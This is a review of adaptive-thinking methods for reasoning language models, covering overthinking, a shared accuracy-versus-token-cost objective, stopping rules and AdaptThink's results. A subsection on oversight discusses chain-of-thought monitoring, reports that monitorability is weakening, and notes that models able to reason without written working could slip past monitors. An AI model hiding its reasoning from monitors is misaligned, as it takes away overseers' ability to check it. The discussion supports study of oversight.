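# Adaptive Thinking in Language Models: How Methods Decide Whether and How Long to Reason, What They Optimise and What They Assume

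## Reasoning models, thinking tokens and single-turn benchmarks

Adaptive thinking is a family of methods for deciding, based on the question, whether a language model should reason in writing before it answers, and for how long. A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its answer. OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, established this type of model. They performed much better than earlier models in mathematics, programming and science, and their outputs were many times longer. In *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) object that current models apply one strategy to everything, reasoning at length on trivial problems and too little on hard ones.

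### What a reasoning model writes

The output of a reasoning model begins with a thinking block, which is the text between a marker that opens the chain of thought and a marker that closes it. The answer follows. Suppose the question is how many rolls a baker has left after filling 4 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. The output might run as follows, with the two markers described in words:

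> *(opening marker)* Four trays of 12 make 48. The baker sells 30, so 48 − 30 = 18. Wait, is it 12 per tray or 12 in all? The problem says "each", so it is 12 per tray and the answer is still 18. *(closing marker)* The baker has 18 rolls left.

The tokens between the markers are called thinking tokens. "Thinking" is the field's label for this text, not a claim about what goes on inside the model. The model stops thinking by generating the closing marker, which is an ordinary token, so outside software can change when it stops. The software can insert the marker early, which makes the model answer from what it has written so far, or replace the marker with a word such as "Wait", which makes the model continue thinking.

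Software can also supply an empty thinking block. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which much of the research in this field uses, have a think mode and a no-think mode in the same weights, and an empty block at the start of the output selects no-think mode. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers fine-tuned their largest models on a mixture of examples with and without thinking, and the models could then also answer from incomplete thinking without being trained to.

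In some models, emptying the thinking block is not equivalent to switching thinking off. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested 21 open models that handle images and video, 13 of them with an official think mode. For the Qwen3.5 models, both settings produce the same prompt. Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma get an extra line or flag in think mode, and they scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with an emptied thinking block than with thinking switched off. Small models sometimes fail to close the block. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 4-billion-parameter Qwen models that never closed it on a fair number of prompts and would have continued until they filled their context window, so the evaluators imposed a 32K-token cap.

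Thinking tokens cost money and time because each one requires another pass through the network, and the passes have to happen one after another. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan et al., 2026) notes that users routinely wait tens of seconds for the first word of an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on 366 competition problems from 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without a thinking block, averaged 711 output tokens on the same problems. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens and an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, DeepSeek-R1 needs about 9 cents and three minutes per problem, and GPT-4o needs less than a cent and 14 seconds. The longer reasoning improved accuracy, with DeepSeek-R1 solving 61.8% of the problems and GPT-4o 24.7%. DeepSeek-R1 also varies its length to some extent without any added method, from under 7,000 tokens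 on the simple problems in this set to over 18,000 on the hardest, though its developers concede that it still reasons too long on easy questions.

### When more thinking helps and when it hurts

More thinking produces more correct answers, up to a point. The largest Qwen3 model improved smoothly on mathematics, coding and science tests as its developers raised the limit on its thinking tokens. But the gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer. On *MMR-Life* (2026), a test of reasoning over several images of real-life scenes, scores across models rose roughly with the logarithm of reasoning length, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gives about the same gain as going from 8,000 to 16,000. Longer reasoning did not improve scores on some types of question, including inductive reasoning.

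Longer thinking can also lower accuracy. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) replaced the end-of-thinking marker with "Wait" each time a model generated it. In one setting, accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 thinking tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three small models they tried. They argue that longer thinking makes a model's answers more varied, which helps a little when the most likely answer is wrong but eventually spreads the answers too widely. This is good evidence that forcing a model to keep thinking can do harm, but weaker evidence about thinking it would have produced unprompted, because a model that meets its tenth "Wait" is probably in a situation it rarely saw in training.

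A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), finds the same inverted U in several other studies and adds that wrong answers tend to come with longer chains of thought. That correlation alone does not show that longer reasoning causes errors, because hard questions lead to both. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) controls for difficulty by measuring length relative to the usual length of a correct answer to the same question. In three Qwen3 models, length made little difference on easy or very hard questions, but on questions the model solves some of the time, accuracy peaked near the usual length.

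Overthinking is thinking that continues after it has stopped improving the answer, or that makes the answer worse. Yue, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink It*, attribute part of it to low confidence in intermediate results, which leads to repeated checking. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, which wastes tokens after the model has reached a correct answer but doesn't change that answer, from harmful overthinking, which replaces it with a wrong one. To tell them apart, they cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model give a trial answer at that point. Stopping at the first correct trial answer would have scored nearly 10 points higher on average than letting the models think as normal, across benchmarks that combine images and text.

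No real system could achieve that gain in full, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key, and lucky guesses count as successes. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the entire gain, though, since harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where guessing correctly is easier.

Zhai and colleagues applied a similar procedure to text-only mathematics, using correct solutions from four reasoning models. On average, they could remove 61% to 93% of the steps from the end, depending on the model and the test, and still get the right answer. Even on the hardest problems, they could remove 46% to 85%. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same shortened reasoning, they could remove only 31% to 60%. Zhai and colleagues attribute the largest of these gaps to a model's affinity with the format of its own reasoning.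 Alternatively, many of the questions may have been easy enough for the reasoning models to answer with little help from the written steps. The figures would then reflect the ease of the questions as much as the redundancy of the reasoning.

### Four single-turn benchmarks

Most of this evidence comes from single-turn benchmarks, as does most of the evidence for adaptive thinking methods. In these benchmarks, the model answers one question with one output, a program marks the answer, and nothing the model wrote affects the next question. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) tabulates the test sets researchers use, and four of them recur.

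| Benchmark | Questions | What a question looks like | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | A grade-school word problem with a few steps of arithmetic, like the one about the baker | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 | A competition problem from one of seven subjects and five difficulty levels, such as finding all real solutions of an equation | A number or expression |
| AIME | 30 a year | A harder competition problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, such as counting the colourings of a figure under given rules | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
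| GPQA Diamond | 198 | A graduate-level question in biology, physics or chemistry, such as naming the product of a series of reactions | One of four options |

The score is accuracy, the share of questions with the right final answer, and the reasoning is not graded. Each of the 30 AIME problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so Qwen3's developers drew 64 answers to each question and averaged the results; for GPQA Diamond they drew ten. Repeated sampling reduces the effect of random variation in the model's answers, but not the effect of which problems the examiners chose that year. Researchers also report the average number of tokens per answer. Zhu and Li observe that most do not report time in seconds, because it depends heavily on hardware and software.

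How much thinking helps varies widely between benchmarks. With the same weights in both modes, the largest Qwen3 model went from 40.1% without thinking to 85.7% with it on AIME 2024, from 62.9% to 71.1% on GPQA Diamond, and from 91.2% to 98.0% on MATH-500. On GSM8K there may be no gain. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) ran the smaller Qwen3-8B in both modes under equal limits on total output. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only at a limit of 2,048 tokens, where it used 744 tokens on average against 153. At a limit of 256 tokens it scored 18.0% against 87.5%, because 98.6% of its outputs hit the limit. Such a score barely measures the quality of the reasoning, so comparing methods under a tight limit requires checking how many outputs reached an answer.

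### Agents, turns and trajectories

An agent is a model that works on a task over many turns by taking actions and reading their results. An agent that repairs a program might search for a file, read it, change a line, run the tests, and change the line again if a test fails. Each turn consists of an action, the thinking before it and the result after it, and the whole sequence of turns is called a trajectory. Answering a GSM8K question is a trajectory with one turn and no result to read. In the repair task, opening a file takes very little thought, but finding the fault may take a lot. A wrong edit also changes what the agent sees next, and the agent usually gets a score only at the end.

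Thinking can greatly affect success in such tasks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models act in turn on a bomb that changes as they work. Teams using Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without thinking, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens, and 59.7% with no cap. With the cap, teams ran out of time less often than without thinking but took slightly more wrong actions, so limited thinking got them to act without making them more accurate. Agents can also overthink, and Zhu and Li list a score that rates trajectories for overthinking.

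### Entropy and reinforcement learning

Many adaptive methods read the model's uncertainty from its token probabilities. At each step the model assigns a probability $p(a)$ to every token $a$ that could come next. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

With four possible tokens, two cases might look like this:

- Probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give $H \approx 0.24$ bits.
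- Probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 give $H = 2$ bits.

Entropy is low after "48 − 30 =", where a competent model puts nearly all the probability on "18", and high after "Wait,", where many continuations are plausible. High entropy means uncertainty about the next token, which may only be a choice between two ways of saying the same thing.

Other adaptive methods change the model by training, usually with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. A common algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the current model writes a group of answers, 16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is its distance from the group average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

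$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, within limits on how far one update can move the model. All tokens in an answer get the same advantage, whether or not they contributed to the result. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, the rewards are the same and the question provides no training signal.

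This reward does not depend on length. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% and its outputs grew steadily longer. Zhai and colleagues prove, within a simplified model of reasoning, that no finite expected stopping time is optimal under any reward that ignores length. Intuitively, an extra token carries no penalty and may help. This holds only if extra thinking does no harm, which the results of Ghosal and colleagues put in doubt, but the tendency towards longer outputs is clear.

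### Four points at which a method can intervene

Adaptive thinking methods use four main techniques, which decide at different times. A think/no-think policy decides whether to think when the model has seen only the question. A token budget sets a limit or target for the length of the thinking. *Reasoning on a Budget* (Alomrani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes controllable methods, where the user chooses the budget, from adaptive ones, where the system fits it to the question. Methods that stop on confidence repeatedly score how likely the current answer is to be right as the model thinks, and close the thinking block once the score is high enough. Methods that extend thinking on high entropy make the model think further if its token probabilities show too much uncertainty when it is about to answer or has already answered.

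## The shared objective and five assumptions behind it

Think/no-think policies, token budgets, stopping on confidence and extension on high entropy all set the same quantity: the number of thinking tokens $n$ that the model spends on a question $q$. Weighing the accuracy that these tokens add against their cost gives an objective that all four techniques share:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\Pr(\text{correct}\mid q,\, n_\pi(q)) - \lambda\, n_\pi(q)\big]$$

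Here $\pi$ is the rule that sets the length, $n_\pi(q)$ is the number of thinking tokens it allows for $q$, and $\mathbb{E}_q$ is the average over the questions the model receives. The weight $\lambda$ is the expected accuracy one is willing to give up to save one token. Wu, Gao and colleagues write the objective more generally, as performance minus $\lambda$ times the amount of computation. They use it both for rules a model learns in training and for fixed rules that software applies while the model runs.

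The techniques differ in the values of $n$ they can reach. A think/no-think policy allows only zero or the model's natural length, while a token budget allows any value. Stopping on confidence can end reasoning at any point before the natural end, and extension on high entropy can continue it past that point. Many fixed rules were not designed to maximise the expression above. For example, stopping a model at 95% confidence does not require choosing a $\lambda$. The objective is still a fair way to evaluate these rules, because each one produces an average accuracy at an average number of tokens.

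In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) used a version of the objective directly as a training reward. The reward for a chain of thought was the amount it raised the log-probability of the known right answer, minus a penalty proportional to its length. They then fine-tuned the model on the chains with above-average reward. Llama-3.1-8B reached an average (rescaled) accuracy of 63.5% with 146 output tokens, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens when trained with STaR, an earlier method that trains on chains leading to right answers whatever their length. Only the difference in tokens exceeds the margin of error.

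### Three forms of the objective

The expression above is the penalty form. The budget form fixes the average number of tokens at $B$ and looks for the best accuracy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_q[\Pr(\text{correct})] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[n] \le B$$

The constrained form fixes the accuracy at $A_0$, usually what the model scores when it thinks as normal, and looks for the fewest tokens:

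$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_q[n] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_q[\Pr(\text{correct})] \ge A_0$$

AdaptThink, a think/no-think method, trains under a constraint of this kind.

A short argument shows how $\lambda$ links the three. Suppose a rule is the best one in the penalty form at some $\lambda > 0$, and that it has accuracy $A$ and uses $B$ tokens on average. Any other rule, with accuracy $A'$ and $B'$ tokens, then satisfies $A' - \lambda B' \le A - \lambda B$, which rearranges to

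$$A' \le A - \lambda (B - B')$$

If the other rule uses no more than $B$ tokens, its accuracy cannot exceed $A$, so the original rule also solves the budget form with limit $B$. By the same inequality, any rule with accuracy of at least $A$ uses at least $B$ tokens, so the original rule also solves the constrained form with $A_0 = A$. Wu, Gao and colleagues call the penalty form the Lagrangian relaxation of the budget form, the standard name for replacing a limit with a penalty. Raising $\lambda$ from zero moves the solution from thinking as long as it helps to not thinking at all. The solutions lie on a frontier, the curve of the best accuracy available for each number of tokens.

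The reverse argument fails where the frontier has a dent. No single $\lambda$ leads to the budgets inside the dent, so one has to alternate at random between the rules on either side. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) interpolates between neighbouring policies for this reason. On the resulting frontier, its early-stopping method saved Qwen3-1.7B 41% of its tokens with no loss of accuracy, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks from outside its training data, and 46% with a loss of one percentage point. The paper also compares the accuracy of different methods at fixed savings from 40% to 70%, which is the budget form.

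The link also requires $B$ to be an average over questions. Alomrani and colleagues define the budget form for one problem at a time, and a cap on every question is stricter than an average because tokens left over from an easy question cannot go to a hard one. They consider adaptive methods more practical than methods with a fixed budget, since nobody has to set the budget beforehand. This advantage is smaller than it looks because somebody still has to choose $\lambda$, and a user who knows how long they can wait may not know how much accuracy a token is worth.

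At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, 1,000 tokens are worth one percentage point of accuracy, so one additional right answer is worth 100,000 tokens, or $1 at $10 per million tokens. *OS-Pruner* (Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues, 2026) trained stopping policies for one model at positive values of $\lambda$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$. At the same token price, a right answer is worth $10 at the low end of that range and 10 cents at the high end.

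Values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not always comparable. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the best budget falls to about 6,000 tokens at $\lambda = 0.5$ and about 2,000 at $\lambda = 1$. These values must multiply a rescaled token count, because a penalty of half a correct answer per token would rule out thinking altogether. *Re-FORC* (2025) lets the user, rather than the developer, choose $\lambda$ when asking the question. The system then uses a forecast of the gains from further thinking to decide how long to think.

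### When to stop thinking

The stopping rule follows from the penalty form. Suppose the model has written $n$ thinking tokens and could write $\Delta$ more. Continuing changes the objective by

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid q, n+\Delta) - \Pr(\text{correct}\mid q, n) - \lambda\Delta$$

So the model should continue while the expected gain from more thinking exceeds the token penalty, $\lambda\Delta$. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, another 500 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of a right answer by more than half a percentage point. *CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the limit of small $\Delta$, where the model should continue while the slope of the accuracy curve exceeds $\lambda$. On an easy question the curve soon flattens and the model should stop early, while on a hard one it may keep climbing for thousands of tokens.

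Comparing slopes works only if returns diminish steadily. Consider a question on which the model's chance of being right stays at 20% for the first 4,000 tokens, while it tries approaches that fail, and then climbs to 70% by token 8,000. The slope at the start is zero, so a rule that looks only at the next few tokens stops immediately. Yet the whole stretch gains 50 points and costs only 8 at $\lambda = 10^{-5}$. Ehab and colleagues avoid this error by comparing the present answer with the value of continuing and then stopping at the best later moment. If $A_i$ is the chance that an answer after step $i$ is right, and the next step takes $\Delta_i$ tokens, the value of the position is

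$$V_i = \max\big\{A_i,\; \mathbb{E}[V_{i+1}] - \lambda \Delta_i\big\}$$

The model should stop when the first term is at least as large as the second. The tokens it has already written are not part of this comparison, because stopping cannot recover them.

This rule goes back to Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), which defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus a penalty for the time the computation takes. A reasoner should keep carrying out the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then act.

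### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 80% of a model's questions are easy. It gets 95% of these right without thinking and 96% with thinking, which uses 2,000 extra tokens per question. The other 20% are hard, and it gets 20% of these right without thinking and 70% with thinking, which uses 8,000 extra tokens per question. The model can think in full or not at all. In the table, the net score is accuracy in percentage points minus a penalty for the extra tokens, also in points.

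| The model thinks on | Accuracy | Extra tokens per question | Net score, λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Net score, λ = 10⁻⁵ | Net score, λ = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 80.0% | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Easy questions only | 80.8% | 1,600 | 80.5 | 79.2 | 64.8 |
| Hard questions only | 90.0% | 1,600 | 89.7 | 88.4 | 74.0 |
| All questions | 90.8% | 3,200 | 90.2 | 87.6 | 58.8 |

Thinking only on the hard questions halves the extra tokens, from 3,200 to 1,600 a question, and lowers accuracy from 90.8% to 90.0%. On an easy question, thinking raises accuracy by one percentage point and uses 2,000 tokens, which is a gain of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ correct answers per token. On a hard question, it raises accuracy by 50 points and uses 8,000 tokens, a gain of $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ per token. Thinking only on the hard questions is best when $\lambda$ lies between these two values. The model should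 always think if $\lambda$ is lower and never think if it is higher.

In the same example, the model has to think on every question and saves no tokens if the constrained form allows no loss of accuracy, but it saves half the tokens if a loss of one point is allowed. Real methods do save tokens without losing accuracy, because real models overthink, which the example leaves out. A cap on each question is stricter than the same limit on the average. Always thinking uses an average of 3,200 extra tokens per question, but a cap of 3,200 would cut short the thinking on every hard question.

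### What the saving depends on

If thinking raised accuracy by 10.8 points and used 3,200 tokens on every question, it would not matter which questions the model chose to think on. Thinking on half of them would halve both the gain and the tokens, giving an accuracy of 85.4%. The result is the same if the questions differ, as in the example, but the model picks half of them at random. Thinking only on the hard questions also uses an average of 1,600 tokens per question but gives 90.0%, so the additional 4.6 points come entirely from recognising which questions are hard.

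The model will sometimes misjudge whether a question is hard, and one kind of error does much more harm than the other. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, failing to think on a hard question loses 50 points and saves tokens worth 8, a net loss of 42. Thinking needlessly on an easy question gains 1 point but uses tokens worth 2, a net loss of 1. The model should therefore think unless the chance that the question is hard is below 1 in 43, or about 2.3%. A classifier that labels most questions correctly can still lead to poor decisions if most of its errors are hard questions labelled easy.

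The results of Ehab and colleagues show how much the percentage saved can differ between questions. With a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, their method cut average reasoning from 1,219 tokens to 496 on GSM8K (59%) and from 9,873 to 9,190 on AIME (7%). Accuracy fell by less than a point on each. Both savings are about 700 tokens per question. In a workload with equal numbers of GSM8K and AIME questions, the total saving would be only 13%, because the AIME answers use most of the tokens. The percentage saved on an easy benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of the percentage saved on a mixed workload.

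*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) provides one measure of how well a system can recognise these differences. Stopping at the best sentence in hindsight reduced thinking tokens by 72% and raised accuracy by 8%. The paper's practical method, which monitors how close the model is to ending its thinking unprompted, cut tokens by up to 30%. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because choosing in hindsight also benefits from lucky guesses.

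Deciding before the thinking begins can save more tokens, but less information is available at that point. Li, Hou and colleagues, in *Adaptive Thinking*, use the model's internal state as it reads the question to predict how much repeated attempts would agree on an answer. Low agreement indicates that the question needs longer thinking. Setting budgets this way used 20% to 60% fewer thinking tokens at the same accuracy, so the question alone evidently provides a good deal of information about its difficulty. The chain of thought provides more, since the forecasts in *Re-FORC* become more accurate as the reasoning proceeds.

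A method may also save tokens by shortening its reasoning on every question, without distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. To check for this, De Sabbata and colleagues split their test questions by whether the model could answer them without reasoning. All the methods they compared produced shorter reasoning on the easy questions, and theirs widened the difference, with chains up to 50% shorter.

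*Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* (2026), a survey that audits 15 systems and families of methods, finds adaptive rules most credible when the signal behind the decision takes much less computation than it saves and is calibrated near the threshold. A signal is calibrated if about 5% of the questions with an estimated 5% chance of being hard are in fact hard. In the invented example, the threshold is 2.3%, so if the estimate were 1% and the true figure 5%, the model would skip thinking when it should think.

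### The five assumptions

The calculation was easy because each question was a separate object with one difficulty and one price. Five assumptions of this sort, the homogeneity assumptions, connect the formula to the methods:

1. **A task has one difficulty, so one decision or rule covers it.** The formula relies on this when it makes the chance of success depend on $q$ and a single number $n$. In an agent's trajectory, the same total can bring success or failure depending on which turns get the tokens.
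2. **Questions are independent and do not share a budget.** This makes the objective an average of separate terms, which a method can maximise one question at a time. A fixed $\lambda$ can ration an average budget over many separate questions. If the turns of one task have to fit into one context window or deadline, the right price depends on how many tokens remain and how much work is left.
3. **Tokens are the only cost, and each costs the same.** The cost term is $\lambda n$, a straight line through zero.
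4. **An answer can be drawn at any moment and checked.** The stopping rule compares the chance of being right now with the chance later, so there has to be an answer at both moments and a way of estimating whether it is right.
5. **One threshold or $\lambda$ means the same for every input.** In the formula, $\lambda$ is a constant that does not vary with $q$.

Some of these assumptions are questionable even for single-turn benchmarks. *Adaptive Computation in the LLM Era* finds that papers differ in whether they count calls to a checking model, rejected samples and time spent in a queue, so many headline savings are not comparable. For example, a method that draws a 30-token trial answer after every 100 thinking tokens generates 30% more tokens than a count of thinking tokens alone would show. How much an extra token matters also depends on the use, because every second of delay matters to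 a person waiting at a screen but may not matter for a job that runs overnight.

Getting a model to answer early can be difficult. To train their stopping policies, Ehab and colleagues graded a trial answer after every paragraph of thinking. They had to write the beginning of each trial answer themselves, because otherwise two of their three models kept reasoning in the answer section when the thinking block ended very early. That moved tokens from the thinking block to the answer section, and the stopping policies lost much of their control over the total number of tokens.

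Sometimes the thinking block contains no answer. On a problem about multiplying polynomials, one model used the block only to recall the method and left the multiplication for the answer section. Ni and colleagues report that 16% of the completed thinking blocks from Qwen3-1.7B, on questions like those in training, ended without an answer that a program could read. When an agent is halfway through a repair, there may be nothing to grade until the tests run.

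Wu, Xie and colleagues relax the fifth assumption by replacing the single $\lambda$ with a separate $\lambda_q$ for each question, lower for hard questions than for easy ones. During training they judge difficulty by the share of 16 attempts that succeed. When more than 75% succeed, longer correct answers earn smaller rewards than shorter ones, and when fewer than 25% succeed, longer correct answers earn larger rewards. This may be a useful training device, but the objective does not require it. A single $\lambda$ already gives hard questions more tokens, because their accuracy keeps rising for longer, and lowering $\lambda$ for them as well moves tokens to where they improve accuracy less. A separate $\lambda_q$ is justified when correct answers differ in value, as they do between a question about a drug dose and one about a film title, but difficulty is a poor measure of that value.

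Ehab and colleagues prove that a fixed confidence threshold can do arbitrarily worse than the best rule, even if the system knows the exact chance that its current answer is right. Their proof uses two partial chains of thought with the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of being right. The first is certain to succeed after one more token, while the second is certain to fail after a long continuation. The best rule continues the first chain and stops the second. A threshold has to treat them alike because their confidence is the same, and its expected score is at most $\varepsilon$. The best rule scores about one half if the penalty per token is small, so the ratio of its score to the threshold's grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

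Ehab and colleagues constructed this as a worst case, so it doesn't show the typical loss. But the information that a threshold leaves out also matters in practice. Ni and colleagues trained a small network to predict, among other things, whether a correct answer would appear at any later point and whether the current answer would match the final one. Adding either prediction improved stopping decisions compared with using only the probabilities that the current and final answers were correct.

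### Reasoning text as a means of oversight

The objective values a thinking block only for its effect on the answer, but people also use thinking blocks to oversee models. Developers now commonly have one language model monitor another's actions, chain of thought or both, as Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a December report from the UK AI Security Institute. They find that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models solved problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. Such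 a model gains less from thinking, so at any given token price the objective will more often favour an answer with no reasoning to read. *Monitoring monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. It also finds that a smaller model at high effort can match a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation overall. Someone who counts only accuracy and computation would choose the larger model, even where being able to check the model's reasoning is worth the extra computation.

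## Learning whether to think: think/no-think policies

A model with a think/no-think policy chooses whether to think by generating a single token, the mode token. In some models, this is the first token after the marker that opens the thinking block. If it is the closing marker, the block is empty and the answer follows. If it is an ordinary word such as "Alright", the model thinks. Other models instead write a special mode token before the block. The policy is the probability that the model gives to each option.

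### AdaptThink's pilot and objective

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) first measured how much thinking helps at each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. It sampled 16 answers per question with thinking and 16 without from a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of 16K tokens. Without thinking, the model used far fewer tokens on levels 1 to 3 and did about as well, with slightly better results on level 1. On levels 1 to 4, thinking raised the pass rate (the share of the 16 answers that were right) for fewer than half of the questions. Thinking raised accuracy over the whole benchmark from 80.6% to 90.2%, so most of its benefit came from the harder questions.

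The training objective follows from this pattern: skip thinking as often as possible without losing accuracy. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ to question $x$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $N(y)$ be 1 if the answer has an empty thinking block and 0 otherwise. Then AdaptThink looks for

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}[N(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}[R(x,y')]$$

where $y'$ is an answer from the original model. Replacing the constraint with a weighted term, and dividing by the weight, gives

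$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, N(y) + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)\big]$$

$\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the original model's accuracy on the question, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from 16 answers before training. The bonus $\delta$ is the accuracy one is willing to give up to skip a thinking block. They fix it at 0.05 instead of adjusting it until the constraint holds, so accuracy is not guaranteed to stay level.

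This bonus is fixed per block, whatever the block's length. With the 7B model, no-think mode saves about 400 tokens on an average GSM8K question and about 8,400 on an AIME question. A $\delta$ of 0.05 therefore gives a bonus per token saved of $1.25 \times 10^{-4}$ on GSM8K but only $6 \times 10^{-6}$ on AIME, so the per-token incentive to skip thinking is stronger where skipping saves fewer tokens.

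The expression inside the brackets is also the advantage that training assigns to each answer:

$$A(x,y) = \delta\, N(y) + R(x,y) - \bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

Suppose the original model gets 92% of its answers to a question right, and the model in training gets 90% right without thinking and 93% with it. With $\delta = 0.05$, the average advantage is $0.05 + 0.90 - 0.92 = 0.03$ without thinking and $0.93 - 0.92 = 0.01$ with it, so training favours no-think mode. If accuracy without thinking is only 60%, the advantage of not thinking falls to $0.05 + 0.60 - 0.92 = -0.27$, and training favours thinking. The preference switches when accuracy without thinking is 88%, which is $\delta$ below the accuracy with thinking.

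The answers to a single question are too few to show differences this small. Each training step samples 8 answers per question in each mode, so when both accuracies are near 90%, the difference between them has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The model can learn the rule only by pooling evidence from many similar questions.

Zhang and colleagues split the samples evenly between modes because a reasoning model almost never opens with the closing marker, so ordinary sampling would produce almost no answers without thinking for training. They force the first token to be the closing marker in half of the answers and a word such as "Alright" in the other half, and the model generates the rest. The loss corrects for the forced split by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the forced sampling. Because the split continues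 throughout training, the model still generates answers in a mode it would otherwise have stopped using. With plain GRPO, average length on MATH-500 fell only to about 3,500 tokens before rising again, while AdaptThink brought it below 2,000.

### AdaptThink's results

Zhang and colleagues used about 40,000 competition problems to train two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each cell in the table gives accuracy followed by the average number of tokens.

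| Model and benchmark | Always thinks | Never thinks | AdaptThink | No-think answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0%, 978 | 69.8%, 280 | 83.1%, 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 80.6%, 4,887 | 67.2%, 658 | 82.0%, 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 12,073 | 14.0%, 2,190 | 31.0%, 6,679 | 40.4% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9%, 682 | 85.1%, 283 | 91.0%, 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 90.2%, 3,674 | 80.6%, 697 | 92.0%, 1,875 | 76.6% |
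| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.5%, 10,306 | 24.2%, 1,929 | 55.6%, 8,599 | 6.3% |

On average, the 1.5B model gained 2.4 points of accuracy with 53.0% fewer tokens, and the 7B model gained 2.3 points with 40.1% fewer. Both models think more often on harder benchmarks and, within MATH-500, at higher difficulty levels. Training on 40,000 problems may also have improved the answers themselves, so the accuracy gains do not prove that the models choose well when to think.

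The results for other values of $\delta$ fit that suspicion. With no bonus, the 1.5B model gained 5.5 points and still skipped thinking on 70.4% of GSM8K questions and half of MATH-500 questions. At $\delta = 0.1$, it lost half a point and used 64.5% fewer tokens. A larger bonus did not always mean less thinking. On GSM8K, the share of no-think answers was 55.6% at $\delta = 0.01$, 86.9% at 0.05 and 71.8% at 0.075.

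The policy skips thinking less often outside mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, both models skipped it on only about 16% of questions. Accuracy rose from 35.7% to 42.2% for the 1.5B model, with 39% fewer tokens, and from 63.4% to 63.6% for the 7B model, with 32% fewer. The skipped questions probably account for less than half of those savings, and the rest must come from shorter thinking on the other questions.

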